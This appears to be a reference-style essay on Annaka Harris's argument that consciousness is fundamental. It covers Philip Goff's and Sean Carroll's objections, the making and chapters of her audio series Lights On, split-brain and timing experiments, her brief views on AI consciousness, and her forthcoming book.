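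Unity is also only one of several problems that Chalmers groups under the same name. Physicists recognise only a handful of basic properties of matter, such as mass and charge, so it is unclear how these could produce every colour, taste and smell. The layout of a person's visual field is also nothing like the arrangement of cells in the brain. Neither problem depends on a self, so removing the self doesn't solve them. Chalmers thinks a satisfactory solution has to deal with all of these problems, and that anyone proposing a solution should at least say which problems it covers.

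He also objects that experiences are properties, and properties presumably have to belong to something, which looks like a subject. Harris can answer this objection more easily by saying that experiences belong to the matter in a region of spacetime, and a region of spacetime doesn't require an inner observer.

Her idea is less new than she suggests. Chalmers says that James himself, the physicist Ernst Mach and the philosopher Bertrand Russell all at least entertained the view that there are no subjects. Harris's contribution is to combine this view with the picture of consciousness as a field, and to explain it clearly for readers without philosophical training.

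### Goff's reply

Philosophers have taken some notice of Harris's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers it in a short section, "Getting Rid of Subjects", as one of six kinds of solution. That is unusual for a writer with no academic post, although Goff, who co-wrote the entry, had edited Harris's paper. *A. Harris’s Panpsychism as Fundamental Field*, an entry in Closer to Truth's online catalogue of theories of consciousness, calls her solution "disarmingly simple".

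The most direct reply also came from Goff. Her paper was part of a collection of responses to his book *Galileo's Error*, and he answered the contributors in *Putting Consciousness First* (2021). He called her solution "intriguing" but wasn't convinced that it removes every form of the problem. He asked whether the consciousness of a brain's particles can explain the consciousness of the brain, the way water's molecules explain why it is liquid.

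If Harris says yes, she has to show how the explanation works, and she faces the combination problem again. If she says no, the brain's consciousness is something extra. Physicists may be able to explain everything a body does by what its particles do. In that case, this extra consciousness would have no effect on anything, and Goff's thoughts would play no part in which words he typed.

Goff tries to avoid both results by treating subjects and their experiences differently. On his theory, particles' experiences explain human experiences, so human experiences can affect behaviour. But nothing simpler explains the subjects who have these experiences, and Harris rejects such subjects. She responded to his theory in an earlier draft, but Goff, as editor, advised her to concentrate on her own position because space was short.

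Harris can't easily accept that consciousness has no effects, because of the exception she made in *Conscious*. She thinks it highly unlikely that she would have taken up the subject without experience, but if her experience has no effect on her brain, it had no effect on what she wrote about it. Her better option is probably to answer yes and look for a rule for when small experiences become parts of a larger one.

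## Making "Lights On" and speaking in public about the mind

Macmillan Audio released *Lights On*, Harris's ten-part audio documentary, on March 18, 2025. Over about eleven hours, she asks scientists and philosophers whether consciousness is fundamental, meaning a basic feature of nature that nothing simpler produces. Harris was still undecided when she finished promoting *Conscious*, but by the end of the series she thought consciousness probably was fundamental.

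### How she made it

*Lights On* began when a producer friend came to Harris with a loose idea for a film based on *Conscious*. She doubted the film would ever get made, but it gave her a reason to interview everyone she wanted to question, and she planned to turn the transcripts into dialogue. She didn't want a conventional documentary because she thinks documentaries work better for explaining things people already understand. She recalled on Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, that a few weeks into the recording her friend pointed out that a podcast would be much easier to make. Macmillan later took on the project as an audiobook.

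Her list of ten people grew to 35, and many of the interviews lasted three or four hours. She was stuck with the audio when someone introduced her to Jay Shapiro, a documentary filmmaker. He listened to all 35 interviews, then started again, and had so many questions that they began meeting weekly on Zoom. About halfway through, they realised he was asking what a listener would ask. They rewrote and re-recorded these conversations to frame the series. Harris told Johnson that the whole project took three and a half years.

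Harris presents the series as a journey in which she changes her mind. But she and Shapiro scripted much of the framing after she had finished the interviews and had a sense of how they had affected her thinking. Listeners therefore hear her early doubts partly as she reconstructed them later.

The finished series uses 19 of the 35 interviews, and Pan Macmillan lists all 19 guests on its audiobook page. Harris says the other interviews were just as interesting but didn't serve the story, and she hopes to release more of them.

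### The ten chapters

Macmillan also put out a free preview of about five minutes for each chapter. The summaries in that feed, *Lights On Audio Documentary Teaser*, give this outline:

| Chapter | Subject | Main interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Mystery, An Introduction | The neuroscience and philosophy of consciousness, partly a review of *Conscious* | None named |
| 2. Is Consciousness Fundamental? | Whether known physics rules the idea out | Philip Goff (philosopher), Adam Frank (astrophysicist) |
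| 3. The Dance | Interpretations of quantum mechanics | Sean Carroll, Brian Greene, Janna Levin (physicists) |
| 4. Plants and Parasites | Whether any plant behaviour comes with experience | Daniel Chamovitz (plant geneticist), Patrick House (neuroscientist), Zoë Schlanger (science writer) |
| 5. The Self | A silent meditation retreat, and how the brain produces a sense of self | Anil Seth, David Eagleman (neuroscientists) |
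| 6. From Signals to Sensations | Giving people new senses | None named; discusses Eagleman's work |
| 7. Memory, Meditation, and Mind | How memory makes people feel like continuous subjects | Christof Koch (neuroscientist), Susan Blackmore (psychologist), Joseph Goldstein (meditation teacher) |
| 8. Space and Time | Whether space and time are basic | Carlo Rovelli, Lee Smolin (physicists), George Musser (science writer) |
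| 9. Consciousness as Fundamental | What physics is ultimately describing | Sara Imari Walker (astrobiologist), Donald Hoffman (cognitive scientist) |
| 10. The Future of Science | Harris's own current view and how science might proceed | Harris's 2023 conference talk |

According to an earlier version of the summaries, the talk in the last chapter comes from a conference called "Treating Consciousness as Fundamental", which Goff and Andrei Buckareff organised at Marist College. One of Harris's slides showed the word "panpsychism" crossed out. She told Carroll she never uses the word now, because it sounds New Age and, like any "-ism", suggests someone has already found the answer.

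The guests aren't a fair sample of scientific opinion. Harris approached Frank first among the physicists because she knew he was open to the idea, and Goff, Hoffman and Koch are all sympathetic to it. But she also sought out opponents. When she called Carroll, who thinks consciousness emerges from the brain, she told him she would like to be talked out of her view so she wouldn't waste her time.

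### From undecided to "more likely"

Harris had agreed with Carroll for most of her life, and in 2020 she was still split between the two views. By chapter 9 of the series, she has come to think consciousness is "more likely a fundamental property than an emergent one".

How sure Harris sounds depends on where she is speaking. In *Lights On*, a short introduction for the arts centre Pioneer Works, she says she became convinced that the idea that consciousness is fundamental "is a possibility". On Mindscape, she told Carroll that she hadn't become convinced of it, then a few minutes later that she was convinced it was "the most rational answer". She probably means that the idea is the best one available but could still be wrong, which she also told him.

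Harris makes her boldest claim in *Consciousness is fundamental*, a 2025 article for the magazine of the Institute of Art and Ideas. She calls the assumption that consciousness arises from complex processing in the brain "likely false" and says she had already made this case in *Conscious*. This overstates the book's position, since she argued there only that panpsychism deserved consideration.

She also uses "fundamental" in two senses. For Pioneer Works, she describes consciousness as a possible basic property alongside gravity and electricity. But she told Big Think that "matter is consciousness at bottom", and that panpsychism doesn't go far enough because it treats consciousness as only a property of matter. The second claim is much bigger because it means that nature's other basic ingredients are made of experience. It is close to idealism, the view that reality is mental, but Harris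 distinguishes her view by denying that minds create matter.

### Where experience begins

Her main argument is still about how experience first appears. In *Conscious*, she found it mysterious that experience could begin in matter that had none. While making the series, she tried to work out where in nature it could begin and ran into the same paradoxes wherever she placed the starting point. She concluded that experience must exist even at the most basic level of nature, though she says she reached this view against her will.

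Maria Popova's admiring review in The Marginalian, *Lights On* (2025), contains a good example of the flaw in this argument. If someone removes atoms from a piano one at a time, it eventually stops being a piano, though no single atom marks the change. Popova uses the piano to explain emergence, but it also shows that a thing can lack a clear starting point without being fundamental, since nobody concludes that each atom is partly a piano.

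Harris could reply that "piano" is vague only because people never agreed on an exact meaning for the word, whereas whether a worm feels anything doesn't depend on how people use words. She could add that even a very dim experience is an experience, so there should be a first one. This is reasonable, and it leaves emergentists with something to explain. But not knowing where experience starts is weak evidence that it has no start, particularly when researchers can't measure experience directly in the simple creatures where it might begin.

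### Split-brain patients

Harris says her intuitions really began to break down when she learned about split-brain patients. These patients seemed remarkably normal even though the main connection between the halves of their brains had been cut. They could hold a conversation and say what they wanted for lunch.

The right half of the brain usually can't speak, but it controls the left hand, so researchers questioned it by showing it cards and having the patient point with that hand. It sometimes gave different answers from the left half, and had different opinions and tastes. When researchers showed a card only to the right half, the patient said there had been no card, but the left hand answered questions about it correctly. Harris describes the two halves as "two islands of consciousness".

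Harris says that scientists find out what is conscious mainly by asking, so they find consciousness only in systems that can answer. But the speaking half of a split-brain patient sincerely denies seeing something that the other half has apparently seen. If reports can miss experience inside a single head, she argues, the lack of reports from a snail or a kidney is very weak evidence that it feels nothing. She makes the same point about patients under anaesthesia, a few of whom have woken during surgery, paralysed, in pain and unable to tell anyone. When patients remember nothing of an operation, it is hard to know whether they felt nothing or simply formed no memories.

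Harris is more careful about this in conversation than in print. She told Carroll that nobody can know for sure that the silent half is conscious, though she thinks it is a reasonable assumption. In the IAI article, she writes that "we now know" the right hemisphere of a patient called Julie has conscious experience.

Even if Harris is right about Julie, the example gives little support to the idea that kidneys could be conscious. The right half of a human brain is one of the most complex objects known, so an emergentist would expect it to be capable of experience. It also answers questions, by pointing rather than speaking. The research is good evidence that consciousness can exist without speech, but it doesn't show that it can exist without a brain.

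### Feelings that come late

The IAI article also argues against the idea that consciousness evolved because it was useful. Someone who sees a bear begins to react before feeling afraid, so the fear can't have triggered the reaction. If feelings don't cause the behaviour they seem to cause, there is less reason to think they evolved in complex animals because they aided survival.

One of her favourite illustrations is an experiment by Eagleman's team on how the brain judges timing:

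1. A participant presses a button and hears a beep.
2. The researchers add a delay before the beep, too short to notice, and gradually lengthen it.
3. The participant's brain adjusts, so the press and the beep still seem to happen together.
4. The researchers suddenly remove the delay.
5. The participant now has the impression that the beep came before the press.

The team used the same trick to build a rock-paper-scissors game that nobody can beat. The computer waits to see the player's choice before making its own, and the player doesn't notice the pause.

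The experiment shows convincingly that the brain constructs the order in which events seem to happen. But this is what one would expect if the brain also produces the experience. The bear example, like the fast tennis serve in *Conscious*, is evidence only against conscious control of very quick reactions. Even if feelings do nothing, they could have evolved as a side effect of something useful. At most, this argument removes one reason to believe in emergence.

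### Space and meditation

Harris's third reason comes from physics. Rovelli and Smolin work on quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. In many such theories, space emerges from something more basic, as temperature emerges from the motion of molecules. Harris suggests that space, like colour, may be the brain's way of representing something quite different. Seth similarly calls perception a "controlled hallucination" because what people see is the brain's best guess about what causes the signals it receives.

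She connects this to meditation, because experienced meditators often report a state in which space and even time seem to disappear. She thinks meditation has already revealed one illusion, the self, and so may reveal others. She adds that consciousness and quantum mechanics aren't necessarily related just because both are mysterious.

That warning also applies to her own argument. Harris told Johnson that most physicists now agree that space is emergent. The idea is popular among quantum gravity researchers, but no experiment has confirmed any of their theories. Even if space is emergent, it doesn't follow that it emerges from consciousness. A meditator's sense of space could also disappear because the brain has stopped representing space, which could happen whether or not space is fundamental.

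### Sean Carroll's objections

Carroll posed the most useful public challenge to Harris's ideas. He told her that physicists understand very well how atoms behave in everyday conditions, and that he is a collection of atoms, which obey the laws of physics when he describes how he feels. He asked how his experiences, if they are fundamental, could affect what he says.

Harris answered that consciousness might not cause anything, but that she didn't know. Carroll then asked whether her view changes the known laws of physics, which he considers the first question for anyone who holds such a view. She said it absolutely doesn't, and that she rules out any idea of hers that contradicts well-established physics. Carroll was pleased to get a clear answer, which he said other defenders of such views had refused to give him.

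But her answer leads to Carroll's main objection. If the physics is the same whether or not consciousness is fundamental, then everything he does would be the same too, including what he says about love and pain. Harris mostly agreed, but replied that a change of perspective can still matter. She compared it to learning that the Earth is round, which changes people's sense of their place in the universe even if it rarely affects their day.

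This is a poor comparison, because a round Earth makes different predictions from a flat one. Ships disappear hull first over the horizon, and travellers can sail around the world. Carroll suggested a better version. Physicists sometimes have two ways of formulating the same theory, with identical predictions, but one is easier to extend. Harris hopes her view will help in this way. She thinks it fits well with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch of reality. Carroll, a leading defender of many-worlds, jokingly accused her of "shameless pandering". Harris's view, however, lacks the equations that come with physicists' alternative formulations.

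Harris could have given a stronger reply to Carroll's question about causes. If matter is fundamentally consciousness, then the behaviour of atoms is what experience looks like from outside. Experience then has effects without being an extra force on atoms, and the laws of physics stay as they are. Harris came close to this when she told Carroll that physics may be describing a structure of conscious experiences. She would still have to explain how the experiences of atoms add up to Carroll's pain, which is the combination problem again, and the reply wouldn't give anyone a way to check whether she is right.

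Some of Carroll's listeners were less patient with Harris than he was. One complained in the comments that she had said little more than "If consciousness is fundamental, that would sure change things."

### New senses as a test

Harris proposes research that would give people new senses. Eagleman has helped deaf and blind people take in sound and light through other senses. Harris is more interested in adding senses that no human has. She interviewed people from a study in which participants wore a belt that vibrated to show magnetic north. One man came to feel direction as immediately as he saw colour. Some movements began to feel pleasant or unpleasant to him, and he grew to love walking up spiral staircases.

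Harris hopes similar tools could one day let people sense what is happening in a plant, or experience a physicist's intuition for relativity. People believe their pets are conscious because people and their pets have enough in common to communicate a little. If a new sense gave people something in common with a plant, they might become as confident that the plant is conscious, or that it feels nothing. She calls this "experiential science". She accepts that it could never be conclusive, but points out that she can't be certain Carroll is conscious either.

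The research sounds worthwhile for its own sake, but it is a doubtful test of her idea. The man who wore the belt learned what it is like for a human being to sense north, but nothing about whether a magnetic field feels like anything. Harris has also spent years arguing that intuitions about consciousness are unreliable, and with this method people would still have to trust their intuitions, only new ones. Trained intuitions can be better than untrained ones, as a chess player's are, but chess players find out when they are wrong, and someone with a strong feeling that a fern is conscious would have no way to do so.

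### Artificial intelligence

Interviewers often ask Harris about AI, but she told Johnson that she thinks about it less than people assume. If consciousness is fundamental, AI systems have experiences, but so do grass and the atoms in a table, and she finds those just as interesting. She expects what something is made of to shape what it feels, though she described this to Carroll as a guess and hasn't explained why material should matter more than organisation. A computer is made of very different material from a brain, so its experience would probably be unrecognisable to a person even if it talked like one. A machine that said "I feel sad" might be feeling something, but not sadness, and Harris worries that people's intuitions would then mislead them badly.

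Seth agrees that language is a poor guide. In an essay for Big Think, he observes that people wonder whether the chatbot Claude is conscious but not AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He draws a different conclusion, though, arguing in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation, so a computer probably feels nothing. He took a similar position in October with the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*. On his blog, *The Elusive Self*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming objects that they define intelligence so broadly that nothing an AI did could count as evidence of consciousness. Harris is open to the reverse objection, since on her view nothing an AI did could count as evidence that it wasn't conscious.

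### Her public role and next book

Harris now appears in public mainly as an advocate for taking this question seriously. A week after *Lights On* came out, she discussed it on her husband Sam Harris' podcast, in the episode *What If Consciousness Is Fundamental?* (2025), which also included an excerpt from chapter 8. Big Think interviewed her for a special issue on consciousness. She told Carroll that when she began writing *Conscious* she was afraid to share her questions with other scientists, and that many are now willing to discuss them. She gave the example of Greene, who she thinks still basically agrees with Carroll but has come to appreciate the mystery.

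At least one of her guests has gone further. In August 2026, Wilkins (2026), in *Wild New Paper Claims Human Brain Doesn't Produce Consciousness*, reported that Koch had argued at a symposium in Portugal, and in an unpublished essay, that consciousness may be fundamental. Koch had been writing along these lines for years. He traces the idea to an experience on a beach in which the boundary between himself and the world seemed to dissolve. He doesn't offer this as evidence, and says the most important task is to find hypotheses that researchers can test. Most of the field is still looking for a biological explanation. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, call understanding the "biophysical basis of consciousness" a substantial challenge for this century.

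Harris's next book, *Unlocking Consciousness*, seems to be at least partly a print version of the documentary. She had told Johnson that listeners kept asking for one. Authors Equity will publish it in April 2027, and Simon & Schuster says it draws on her conversations with Greene, Eagleman, Seth and Rovelli. The book will be 256 pages, much longer than *Conscious*, and includes material on animal minds, AI and free will. The distributor's sales points include its "strong adjacency to Sam Harris's ecosystem", meaning his podcast, app and audience.

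The subtitle is *How Solving the Mystery Could Provoke a Scientific Revolution*. Harris was more modest with Carroll, telling him that treating consciousness as fundamental might open new ways of thinking about physics, but that she had "no idea" where they would lead.
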